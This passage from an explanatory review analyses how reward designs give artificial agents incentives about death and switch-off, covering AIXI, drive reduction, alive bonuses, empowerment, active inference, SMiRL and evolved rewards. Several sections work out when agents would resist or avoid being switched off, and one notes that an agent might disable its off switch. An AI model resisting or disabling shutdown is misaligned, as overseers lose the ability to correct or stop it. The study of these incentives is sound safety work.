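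AIXI becomes overconfident only about dangers it has exposed itself to, so it doesn't necessarily conclude that nothing can kill it. For example, if one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it collects no evidence that jumping is harmless.

Most agents in homeostatic experiments avoid this trap because they keep learning across many lives. In Yoshida's grid world, the table of values persists after each death, so training still includes the fatal steps. A robot that learned only from its own uninterrupted history would be closer to AIXI's position, and a long record without accidents would be weaker evidence of its safety than it seemed.

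### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. It arises because some programs stop making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to happen when the agent is about to die. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. An agent can handle this ignorance by, for example, assuming the worst future its possible rewards allow.

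When rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst possible future is an endless run of zeros, so the agent behaves the same whether a gap in its predictions means death or that future. With other rewards, the gap has a different value under each interpretation. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the gap is worth 0 if it means death but −10 if it means the worst possible future. The suicidal agent therefore seeks the gap, while the pessimistic agent avoids it.

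In the example with two actions, the difference is reversed. The only possible rewards there are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow the gap is a reward of 1 forever. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, so the pessimistic agent prefers it to the safe one, which is a fatal mistake if the gap really is death.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Their framework also lets a designer assign a value to every possible history, including those that end. If endings mean death, someone has to decide what each one is worth, and valuing it at zero becomes a choice that others can inspect.

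### Drive reduction when life can end

Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence proof does not cover an agent that dies away from its set point. If the agent dies at step T and receives no further reward, the same algebra gives

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

where D_T is the drive at death. The last term is exactly what the agent would lose if it lived forever with its drive frozen at D_T. For an agent with this reward, dying is equivalent to staying in its final condition for good. Living on is better than dying now only if the agent's future drive, averaged with the discount weights, will be lower than its present drive.

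The table below compares this reward with two others at γ = 0.9. The calculation is for an agent whose drive will be 1 at every later step if it lives on, and which receives no further reward if a person switches it off. The figures are calculated here from the definitions, not taken from the papers discussed.

| Reward at each step | Living on, if drive is now 0 | Living on, if drive is now 2 | Switch-off now |
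|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall in drive | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cost equal to the drive reached | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Alive bonus of 1 | +10 | +10 | 0 |

With drive reduction as the reward, the agent at drive 0 can only expect to get worse, so it is better off if somebody switches it off. The agent at drive 2 expects to improve, so it has a reason to resist. If it could first eat until its drive fell to 0, it would gain 2 and then do best to accept being switched off, because it would lose part of that gain by staying alive.

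Drive reduction therefore makes survival a means rather than a terminal value. The agent values a fall in drive, so survival is useful to it only while its condition is likely to improve. Whether it prefers to stay on can change from one meal to the next, so a test that switched off only well-fed agents could make the design look entirely compliant.

Penalizing drive and rewarding its reduction are interchangeable only for an agent that never dies, as the second row of the table shows. Yoshida's log-survival reward belongs in this row because it penalizes the agent for the battery's distance from the set point. Hulme and colleagues, as cited in the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, argue that the drive function can resemble the survival curves that ecologists measure. Even if drive were exactly the negative logarithm of survival, rewarding its reduction and penalizing its level would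 still produce different preferences about being switched off.

Deaths from hunger or overeating, by contrast, happen at the edge of the viability zone, where drive is high. Yoshida and colleagues simulated a four-legged animal that dies when either nutrient level falls below −1 or rises above 1, so its drive at death is at least 1. Going from the set point to the nearest fatal limit reduces its total reward by 100 before discounting, without any separate penalty for dying. In Yoshida's 2025 task with moving food, every action except resting incurs a small penalty. An agent that started at its set point and only rested would avoid this penalty but starve in 20 steps and lose 100 in reward.

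This protection doesn't cover every case. An animal with both nutrients at −0.8 is alive and has a drive of 1.28, while one that dies with one nutrient at −1 and the other at 0 has a drive of 1. The formula therefore ranks the second animal's death above living forever in the first animal's condition.

The protection disappears if the software resets the body to its set point when the agent dies and only then calculates the last reward. The agent would then be rewarded for dying as if it had fully recovered. In the example from the table, the agent at drive 2 would receive 2 for dying and 1 for living on. The sum of rewards would again favor death at any drive above zero, as it does when the agent is penalized for its drive at every step.

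### Alive bonuses

An alive bonus avoids these problems by rewarding the agent for every step it stays alive. Such bonuses are common in tests of simulated walking. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of such tasks, a one-legged hopper receives 1 for every step in which it stays upright and within certain limits, and a humanoid receives 5. Both also earn reward for moving forward and are penalized for effort. Most designers who use these tasks want the robot to walk and treat staying upright as a means to that end, but the robot receives the bonus whether or not it goes anywhere.

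Without a bonus for staying alive, an agent that hadn't yet learned to move forward would receive only penalties for its effort, and it could end them by falling over immediately. But too large a bonus can discourage walking. Suppose standing still is safe, while walking earns an extra 1 per time step but has a 1 percent chance per time step of causing a fall that ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a bonus of 5 per time step, standing is worth 500 and walking about 302, so the agent stands still. With no bonus, standing is worth nothing and walking about 50, so it walks.

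*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much pressure to survive such a constant supplies, and found that it was about as much as the agents could use. The reward for a simulated muscle-driven body was 1 − f, where 1 is the constant and f is a penalty for effort. When the experimenters removed f and trained agents on survival alone, the estimated survival rate was 68.3 percent, against 69.1 percent with the full reward, a difference within the margin of error. Episodes were slightly longer, at 935 steps instead of 922, but the agents used more muscle effort and exceeded the body's operating limits by more.

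A designer can combine a survival bonus with a penalty for drive. If the agent in the table lost 1 per step for its drive and received a bonus of 1, it would be indifferent between living and dying. With a bonus of 2, living on would be worth 10. The size of the bonus determines how bad a life the agent will prefer to death and how much other reward it will give up to avoid being switched off.

### Lifetime as the goal

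Without discounting, an alive bonus of 1 per step adds up to the length of the agent's life. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* (Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum, 2024) uses expected lifetime directly as the objective in a model of fruit flies that must decide whether learning is worth the energy. In experiments, flies that had learned to associate two stimuli died about 20 percent sooner than others when starved afterward. Starving flies stop forming the energy-intensive kind of long-term memory of unpleasant events.

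The model gives each simulated fly a *hazard*, its probability of dying on a given day. Part of the hazard comes from hunger and rises steeply as energy runs low, from about 2 percent a day in a well-fed fly. The rest comes from approaching an odor that signals danger. A fly can learn to avoid the odor through a memory that uses little energy but fades within days, or through a lasting memory that uses more. Simulated flies with only the short-lived memory never avoided the odor more than 70 percent of the time. Those with only the lasting memory avoided it almost perfectly after about four days but were more likely to starve. The flies that lived longest switched between the two, depending on their energy reserve and on how far the outcome differed from what they expected.

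Jiang and colleagues compare these strategies by how long the flies live, but their synapses don't learn from lifetime. The synapses learn only from a punishment for approaching the odor, which is equal to the added hazard. Avoiding the odor earns zero.

In this model, discounting doesn't need a separate parameter. A danger ten days away matters less than one today because the fly may already be dead by then. With a constant hazard of 10 percent a day, the chance of being alive is multiplied by 0.9 each day, just as γ = 0.9 would discount a reward for each day of delay. This supports the reviewer who told Keramati and Gutkin that animals probably discount because their future is uncertain. An agent in greater danger should also discount more steeply, whereas a designer who sets γ by hand usually keeps it fixed.

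### Self-preservation without a reward

An agent can also avoid death without receiving any reward. *Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes a Self-Preserving Agent, which has a simulated physiology and can get trapped in a death state if it fails to reach its goals. It chooses goals by their effect on its *empowerment*, which measures how much control its actions give it over what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight different outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices pick out one of eight. A dead agent has only one possible future, so its empowerment is 0.

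The agent predicts where and when each plan would end, and how its body would change along the way. It then chooses the sequence of plans with the largest predicted gain in empowerment. It therefore finds food before it is in danger, since starving would leave it with no options. Ringstrom presents the design as a proof of principle that self-preservation does not require a reward signal.

The agent still maximizes a number, so the difference from reinforcement learning is smaller than the title suggests. But that number, empowerment, is never negative and is always zero in death, so shifting the scale can't make death attractive to this agent, as it can for AIXI. Survival has instrumental value for the agent because it must be alive to have any options, and this remains true even when it has no particular task left. If its model of the world included an off switch, it would treat being switched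 off like any other death. It would also have a reason to avoid being locked in a room, which would leave it alive but with fewer options.

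## Surprise-minimizing agents and the dark-room problem

Ringstrom's agent preserves itself without receiving a reward. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, a theory meant to cover every living thing, also leaves out reward. According to Friston, organisms survive by avoiding states that would be improbable for their kind. Engineers have built artificial agents on this idea. *Active-inference* agents have a description of the states they should be in and act to reach those states. Agents trained with a method called SMiRL have no such description and seek situations that resemble their own recent past.

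### Surprise and free energy

In this theory, *surprise* is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model assigns to what it observes. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. An animal that keeps returning to the same few conditions, such as a body temperature near 37°C, has low surprise on average.

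An agent can rarely calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider everything that might have caused the observation. It can calculate *free energy* instead:

F = −log p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

Here o is the observation, s is its hidden cause, and q(s) is the agent's current belief about that cause. The first term is surprise. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The agent can compute free energy without knowing either term separately, because the formula can be rearranged to use only its beliefs and the joint probability its model gives to each cause and observation.

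Suppose a robot's gauge shows a low battery. Before the reading, the robot's model gave the battery a 20 percent chance of being low, and the gauge is right 90 percent of the time. The reading therefore had a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35. If the robot remains 90 percent sure that the battery is fine, its free energy is 2.12. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a low battery is now 69 percent, and adopting that belief lowers free energy to 1.35. To lower it further, the robot has to change the reading, which it can do by charging. Earlier theories had explained perception as reducing free energy, and Friston extended this explanation to action.

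*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the principle as a conversation. Friston's advice to organisms is to "avoid surprises and you will last longer". He grants that this is partly a tautology and compares it to natural selection, much as Ashby did when explaining why his machines settled down. Read this way, the principle describes whatever has lasted, but does not give an agent the goal of surviving. Friston also denies that it is a recipe for life.

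### Survival as evidence

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy describes the same process as *self-evidencing*. In statistics, the probability that a model gives to the data is the evidence for that model. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability, so an agent that lowers its surprise also increases the evidence for its model. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy adds that the model covers the states the agent expects to occupy and so defines what kind of thing the agent is. When a mouse eats and finds itself warm and fed, it has produced evidence that there is a mouse here, and it keeps confirming its model by staying alive.

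Hohwy's book *The self-evidencing agent* (2026) presents self-evidencing as a principle derived from mathematics and from what it means for a self-organizing thing to exist. On this view, it makes no sense to say that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not. According to New Books Network, the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that the whole approach cannot explain living organisms.

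A machine can gain evidence for its model while making its own survival less likely. Suppose the robot's model had given the battery an 80 percent chance of being low. A low reading would have a surprise of only 0.30, while a full battery would usually produce a reading with a surprise of 1.35. The robot would gather more evidence for its model by letting its battery run down. Organisms with expectations like these would have died out, but a robot has whatever expectations its designer gave it.

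### Why not sit in the dark?

A dark, silent room offers almost no surprises. If animals only wanted to avoid surprise, they would find one and stay there, but they explore, play and get bored. This is the *dark-room problem*. In the 2012 conversation, Thornton argues that an agent that took its probabilities from the raw frequencies of its sensations would do best to block out its senses altogether.

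Friston replies that surprise depends on an agent's model as well as its sensations. Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 at any moment and divides the rest equally among 20 outdoor scenes. Outdoors, as the scene changes, the agent's surprise is about 3.0 at each moment. In an unchanging dark room, its surprise is 4.6 at each moment for as long as it stays. An animal adapted to caves would instead expect darkness and find the outdoors surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) suggests that natural selection can also build in an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. In effect, an organism expects to be fed and active, so it finds an empty room surprising.

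This reply solves the problem by putting the explanation into the agent's model. Thornton tests it with four imaginary camera robots that are sent to film a football match and all minimize surprise, but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern matches its assumptions about texture. The last recognizes that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. Thornton concludes that minimizing surprise is compatible with almost any behavior unless we specify where the probabilities come from.

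Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that this assumes a job for the robots and a period over which to average, neither of which the theory specifies. The objection is especially strong for artificial agents. The robot that does nothing might well have the lowest free energy of the four, but a designer who wanted footage of the match would reject it. In practice, the designer selects a robot that does the job and writes its expectations to fit that job.

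### Hunger is predictable too

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the debate while writing about *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the mind's central aim is to minimize errors in its predictions. Under these theories, hunger need not drive an agent out of the room, because hunger is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If the agent correctly predicts that it will starve, it makes no error and so has no reason to get up.

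An agent could instead predict its own behavior, for example that it doesn't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone accept that this prediction would make the agent leave, but they argue that the theory could then explain anything. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, then they also dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky had objected that "reinforcement" used in this way explains nothing.

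Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that some predictions have to be optimistic. A body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, and the mismatch with its actual glucose level drives it to look for food. The agent could also remove the mismatch by lowering its expectations, but *precision*, the confidence attached to a prediction, prevents this. Some homeostatic predictions have high precision from birth, so the agent changes the world to fit them. In a hunger striker, a political or social expectation temporarily has higher precision than the signals from the body.

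Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that the theory can be tested. Once researchers specify an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, which reflect the conditions under which it can live, its behavior should follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. This answers the charge that the theory can explain anything, but it also means that the survival goal is built into the initial expectations. Evolution has supplied these expectations for animals, but a robot's designer has to decide both what the robot expects and how firmly, because a robot that can easily revise its expectation of a full battery will simply come to expect an empty one.

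Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), responded by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the room. The room now meets all the body's expectations, but most people would still want to leave. This has some force as an objection to a theory of human motivation. A robot whose only preferences concern its battery and temperature, however, would probably stay in the room for good.

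They also argue that optimism reintroduces desires, because a prediction counts as optimistic only if it matches what somebody wants. Pessimistic predictions are another problem. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to step in, but if predictions drove action directly, that expectation would lead the person to drink more.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues also reply, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), that an agent minimizing free energy over a long future has a reason to be curious and explore now, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues don't say how long that future is. They also point out that people replay favorite songs, and take a last trip when terminally ill, though they have little left to gain from better predictions. Curiosity alone also can't keep a machine alive, because an agent that has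 learned everything about its surroundings, including how it will starve, has nothing more to learn by finding food.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, raises a more practical worry about speed. Survival problems are often urgent, but a system that passes on only its prediction errors may need many rounds of guessing and checking before it recognizes an approaching lion.

### Preferences that somebody has to write

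Active-inference agents make the designer's part explicit. They compare possible plans by their *expected free energy*, which for each future step is

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

*Risk* is the KL divergence between the states that the agent predicts under the plan and a *preference distribution*, which gives the states it should be in. *Ambiguity* measures how poorly the agent's observations will reveal the true state, and *novelty* measures how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works. The agent is more likely to choose plans with a lower total.

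The agent has separate distributions for what it expects to happen and what it prefers, so predicting a bad outcome doesn't make it pursue that outcome. But this solution works only by giving the agent something very like a belief and a desire, as Sun and Firestone had suspected.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that designers generally have to specify an agent's preferences in advance, which amounts to designing a reward function. One standard conversion makes each state's probability in the preference distribution proportional to the exponential of its reward, so a state with 2 more units of reward is about 7.4 times as probable.

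The researchers tested agents with four kinds of preference in a grid of nine squares. The agents started in one corner, had to reach the opposite corner in four moves, and did not know in advance what each move did. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans reached the goal. Ten agents with each kind of preference practiced for 200 episodes. Agents with a firm preference for a particular square at every step all succeeded from the eighth episode on. Agents whose preferences specified only the final goal learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering to at least 60 percent in most episodes.

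The drop came from a quirk of the risk term that also matters for survival. Suppose the preference distribution gives the goal a probability of 0.98 and two other states 0.01 each. A plan certain to end in one of those other states has a risk of 4.6. If the agent doesn't know where a plan leads and gives each state a probability of one third, the risk is only 2.0. An unfamiliar plan can therefore look better than one known to fail, even before the agent counts what it might learn. Torresan and colleagues found that agents without step-by-step goals sometimes rated untried, failing plans above successful ones. In their grid, a mistake wasted one episode. In a dangerous environment, the same rule would sometimes favor an untried action that turned out to be fatal.

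### SMiRL and expectations drawn from experience

The computer scientists Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, let the agent's own history supply its expectations. SMiRL stands for surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning. During each episode, the program fits a simple probability model to the states the agent has visited so far. The reward for reaching a new state s is

r = log p(s)

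where p is the model just before the program adds s to the history. Familiar states earn more than strange ones. The agent also receives the model's current parameters as an input, so it can learn to accept strange states now in order to make later ones familiar.

An agent like this has no built-in expectation of being fed or active, so it should have no reason to leave a dark room. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that it may find a trivial way to avoid surprise in a stable environment, so they chose environments where things go wrong if the agent does nothing.

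The SMiRL agent played a small version of *Tetris* with three-square pieces on a board 4 squares wide and 10 high. Its model estimated how often each square was occupied. Careless placement filled the board with ever-changing patterns, while clearing rows kept it nearly empty and easy to predict. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent that received −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. Agents rewarded for novelty built new patterns of blocks and got worse over time.

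In two scenarios based on the shooting game *Doom*, enemies threw fireballs at the SMiRL agent, which learned to dodge them because explosions changed the picture. The measured disorder in what the agent saw was 43.1 lower than for a random player in one scenario and 7.3 lower in the other. SMiRL has less disorder to reduce in calmer games. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, its agent's disorder was only 2.9 below a random player's, while a novelty-seeking agent raised it by 17.2. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

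A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL faced three physical tests. In one, it started at the edge of a cliff, moving forward at 1 meter per second, and learned to brace itself against the ground. In another, it learned to stay on a narrow pedestal while the simulator pushed it and threw boxes at it. On a treadmill moving backward at 1 meter per second, it learned to jump forward but did not walk well until the researchers added a reward for novelty. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tests, while agents rewarded only for novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

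Another test comes close to a literal dark room. Enemies chase the agent through a house with one room they can't enter, behind doors that move between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise at first but less once it was in the room.

A designer can also give a SMiRL agent preferences by filling its history with chosen examples before the episode starts, because the agent treats them the same way as its own past observations. When Berseth and colleagues started the history with a picture of a checkerboard pattern, the *Tetris* agent tried to build one. In a test where the humanoid was also rewarded for walking, starting with eight recordings of walking helped it learn faster and fall less.

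### How the game ends

Berseth and colleagues report in an appendix that SMiRL agents tended to end their episodes as early as possible, although the *Tetris* and *Doom* results suggest that avoiding surprise leads to survival. In *Doom*, the agents did this to return to a familiar starting state, and the researchers had to make the player invulnerable ("god mode") during training. In *Tetris*, the agents quickly stacked the pieces into a single tower, and the researchers changed the game so that losing cleared the board without ending the episode.

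This is partly because the reward in *Tetris* is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be positive. If each of the 40 squares is occupied half the time and the model treats them as independent, the average reward is −27.7 per step. An agent that loses after 10 steps receives 10 such penalties, while one that survives to the 500-step limit receives 500. This is the same incentive to die that the theorems about AIXI describe for negative rewards.

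Keeping the episode running after a loss doesn't remove the problem if the final screen stays frozen. The model would soon learn to predict that screen, and the reward would rise toward zero, its highest possible value, so a dead agent would be in the ideal dark room. Clearing the board after a loss works better because the agent has to keep dealing with new pieces. Losing is then just another change in the picture, and the agent avoids it only because the crowded boards that lead up to it are unusual.

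The *Doom* agents could not die during training, so they learned to dodge because explosions are surprising, not to avoid death. The *Tetris* agents did avoid losing, but only after the researchers had removed an easier way to keep surprise low. In both games, SMiRL rewards agents for seeing predictable images, which coincides with survival as long as the designer controls what happens after death.

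For the humanoid, the reward can be positive or negative, because its model uses probability densities, which can exceed 1. Apart from a constant that Berseth and colleagues leave out, the reward for a single joint is −log σ − (s − μ)²/2σ², where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of its past positions. If σ is 0.1 radians, the average reward is about +1.8 per step. If the designer measures the same joint in degrees, σ is 5.7 and the average reward is about −2.2. The change of units makes no difference in an episode of fixed length, but an agent that can end its episode has a reason to continue when the unit is radians and to stop when it is degrees.

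Berseth and colleagues also trained the humanoid in episodes that continued after it fell. It still learned to fall less often on the cliff and the pedestal, so avoiding surprise must account for at least part of its good balance there. It had difficulty learning the harder treadmill task in these episodes.

### When somebody reaches for the switch

Neither Berseth and colleagues nor Torresan and colleagues tested what their agents would do if a person tried to switch them off, but the formulas give some indication. A SMiRL agent would find a person reaching toward it surprising if this had never happened before, and might avoid the person for the same reason it dodges fireballs. Routine visits would make the approach familiar and weaken that motive. Any remaining motive to avoid being switched off would depend on whether the agent expected positive or negative rewards afterward, which may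 depend on the units its designer chose, such as radians or degrees for joint angles.

An active-inference agent usually plans over a fixed number of steps, so it can foresee switch-off only if its model includes a state for being off. Without that state, the agent has no reason to resist or cooperate. If the state is included, the designer has to give it a probability in the preference distribution. If that probability is 0.001, certain switch-off adds 6.9 to the risk at every remaining step, and the agent will make considerable effort to avoid it. At 0.1, switch-off adds only 2.3, and the agent would find a guarantee of staying on slightly worse than a 10 percent chance of being off, because risk is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the preferred one. At 0.9, the agent would seek switch-off.

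An agent that has never been switched off may expect to learn a lot from being switched off, unless its designer has built in the knowledge that it will observe nothing afterward. Minimizing surprise is the same as avoiding death only for agents whose designers have made death improbable in the preference distribution, and even these agents may misjudge an action they have never tried. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026), a paper on AI safety, nevertheless treats the two as the same.

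A fixed preference distribution also rules out one proposed reason for an agent to accept being switched off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human intervention hinders an agent whatever its goal, as long as the agent treats that goal as settled. The paper's main exception is the *off-switch game* of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. In that game, the agent is unsure what its goal should be and takes a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would be a mistake, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. An active-inference agent with preferences written in advance has no such doubt. Some researchers have built agents that learn their preferences, which could allow for such doubt. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that even an uncertain agent might disable the switch first and decide later whether to stop, if it could get the same information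 another way.

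## Rewards evolved by selection for survival

In most of the designs so far, a designer decides what an agent should prefer. Researchers in artificial life, a field that simulates lifelike processes on computers, have tried leaving that decision to natural selection. In their simulations, each agent inherits a reward function with small random changes and spends its life learning to earn that reward. Agents that find food and avoid danger tend to leave more offspring, so the reward functions that led to this behavior spread through the population.

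The reward that guides an agent's learning can differ from the fitness that determines which agents have descendants. For example, an inherited reward for standing near trees will spread if trees hide agents from predators, even though the reward has no term for predators or for staying alive.

### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman published an influential simulation of this kind in 1991. Each of their agents had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves and changed as the agent learned. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single score for how good its situation was. Agents inherited the evaluation network from their parents, and it stayed fixed throughout their lives.

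*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran it thousands of times, because the original paper left out many settings and had no statistical tests. The simulated world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants, walls, carnivores, and trees in which agents can hide. Each agent has two essential variables, energy and health, and dies when either reaches zero. Each move uses 0.3 of a maximum 100 units of energy, and eating a plant restores the agent's energy to the maximum. A carnivore's attack or a collision with a wall takes away a tenth of the agent's full health.

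The reward is the change in the score from one step to the next:

r = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁

This reward has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's, but it uses a rise in an inherited score instead of a fall in drive. The program makes the agent's last action more likely in that situation if r is positive and less likely if r is negative. An agent whose evaluation network gives low scores near carnivores will learn to avoid them. If the network gives high scores there, the agent will learn to approach carnivores and will probably die before it has many offspring.

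Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each agent's objective as living as long as possible, with a constant reward for every step alive. But their learning rule uses only the change in the score. An agent whose situation never changed would receive zero at every step, however long it lived, so survival affects the agents only through selection.

In the original study, populations that both learned and evolved outlived the others. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each type of population 4,000 times, stopping a run when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. Populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, and those that only learned lasted 1,015. Populations with fixed random networks lasted 905 steps, those that wandered at random lasted 864, and those that evolved without learning lasted 837.

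Most of the benefit therefore came from learning, even with evaluation networks that had never undergone selection. Runs of 2,000 steps give selection little time to work. The agents that evolved also inherited a starting action network, so their 60-step advantage over the pure learners doesn't show how much the inherited goals contributed.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function selection should favor. For a given learning agent and a given range of environments, they define the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

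r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of the agent's life as it learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. One candidate for r is a reward that tracks fitness. The optimal reward can never do worse than this one, and the experiments show that it can do better.

The first experiment takes place in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agent has 75,000 steps in which to learn where everything is and what to do. Singh and colleagues did not simulate evolution. They tested 3,240 reward functions one by one, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every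 combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. Thirst lowers a hungry agent's reward by an extra 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. If the penalty was too large, agents stayed hydrated but didn't eat often enough.

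The penalty probably gives an advantage because the agent gets feedback as soon as it drinks. With a fitness-based reward, the agent must also cross the grid and eat before it learns that drinking was useful. Given unlimited time, its learning algorithm would find the best policy for either reward, so the penalty helps because the agent's life is short.

Water has only instrumental value for fitness, but this reward makes relief from thirst a terminal value for the agent. If the food disappeared for good, drinking would no longer increase fitness, but the agent would keep returning to the water because a reward of −0.01 is better than −0.05.

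The negative rewards also encourage exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, so an action that has brought a penalty looks worse than one it hasn't tried. Using penalties this way is safe only because every agent lives for exactly 75,000 steps. If the agents could die, a run of penalties could make death the better option, as it can for the robot in the maze.

Another experiment put the food in boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but −0.01 when one box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and could collect food efficiently as soon as it appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes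 led to food, and then mostly stayed beside one box. In a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues offer this as an explanation of play, which animals seem to enjoy for its own sake even though its benefits come only later.

### Birth, death and inherited fear

In these experiments the researchers defined fitness and picked the winning reward themselves. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), births and deaths instead determine which rewards persist. The study is a simulation, although Doya's group had earlier worked with the Cyber Rodents, robots that recharge themselves. Up to 450 round prey and 50 slightly larger predators move around a walled square.

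Each agent has a store of energy. Prey gain 1 unit from each piece of food, and predators gain 60 percent of the energy of any prey they catch. Every step uses some energy, and pushing harder uses more. An agent dies when its energy falls below zero, but it can also die earlier. The probability of an earlier death rises slowly with age, and for prey it rises sharply when energy drops below about 15. Agents reproduce without a partner once they have enough energy, which is 20 to 30 units for prey and 240 to 260 for predators.

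The reward at each step is

r = w_eat·n + 0.01·w_act·f + 0.1·w_prey·s_prey + 0.1·w_pred·s_pred

where n is the number of items eaten, f is the force of the agent's movement as a fraction of the maximum, and s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in range to 1 for contact. Offspring inherit the four weights w with random changes. The weights start close to zero, so the first agents have almost no preferences. If a prey animal had a w_eat of 10 and a w_pred of −20, each step in contact with a predator would cost it 2, and five such steps would cancel out a meal.

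The formula has no term for energy or survival. The agent can sense its energy, so it can learn to behave differently when its energy is low, but starving brings no penalty. A prey animal with a positive w_act would keep earning a small reward for moving until it died.

Each agent has its own neural network and trains it with proximal policy optimization, a standard *policy-gradient* method. The method makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. Offspring inherit the reward weights but start with a randomly initialized network, so they have to learn how to act from scratch.

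No agent in this simulation can learn from a fatal mistake, because its network is lost when it dies. Kanagawa and Doya argue that this is why prey need an innate fear of predators. Whether death counts as zero or as a heavy penalty therefore makes no difference to learning, and death matters only because a dead agent has no more offspring. Yoshida's grid-world agents, by contrast, kept learning across many lives.

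### What the weights became

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for 10.24 million steps, or about 500 generations of prey. The weight for eating became strongly positive in both species, and prey also evolved a reward for moving. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight for seeing predators and a strong reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups protected these prey well enough to make individual fear less necessary.

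In one run, both strategies coexisted after the prey split into two lineages at about 5 million steps. Members of the first lineage stayed in larger groups and mostly had a positive weight for predators. Those in the second, more fearful lineage were more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came near. The second lineage became the larger one after 8 million steps.

Kanagawa and Doya then changed how well the predators could hunt by varying the size of their mouths. Prey that lived with large-mouthed predators evolved more fear and a stronger attraction to one another. Predators with the largest mouths tended to evolve a negative reward weight for eating, which made catching prey unpleasant for them. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that greedy predators risk wiping out their own food supply. In one run that they excluded from the comparison, predators with a high reward for eating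 went extinct soon after the prey population collapsed.

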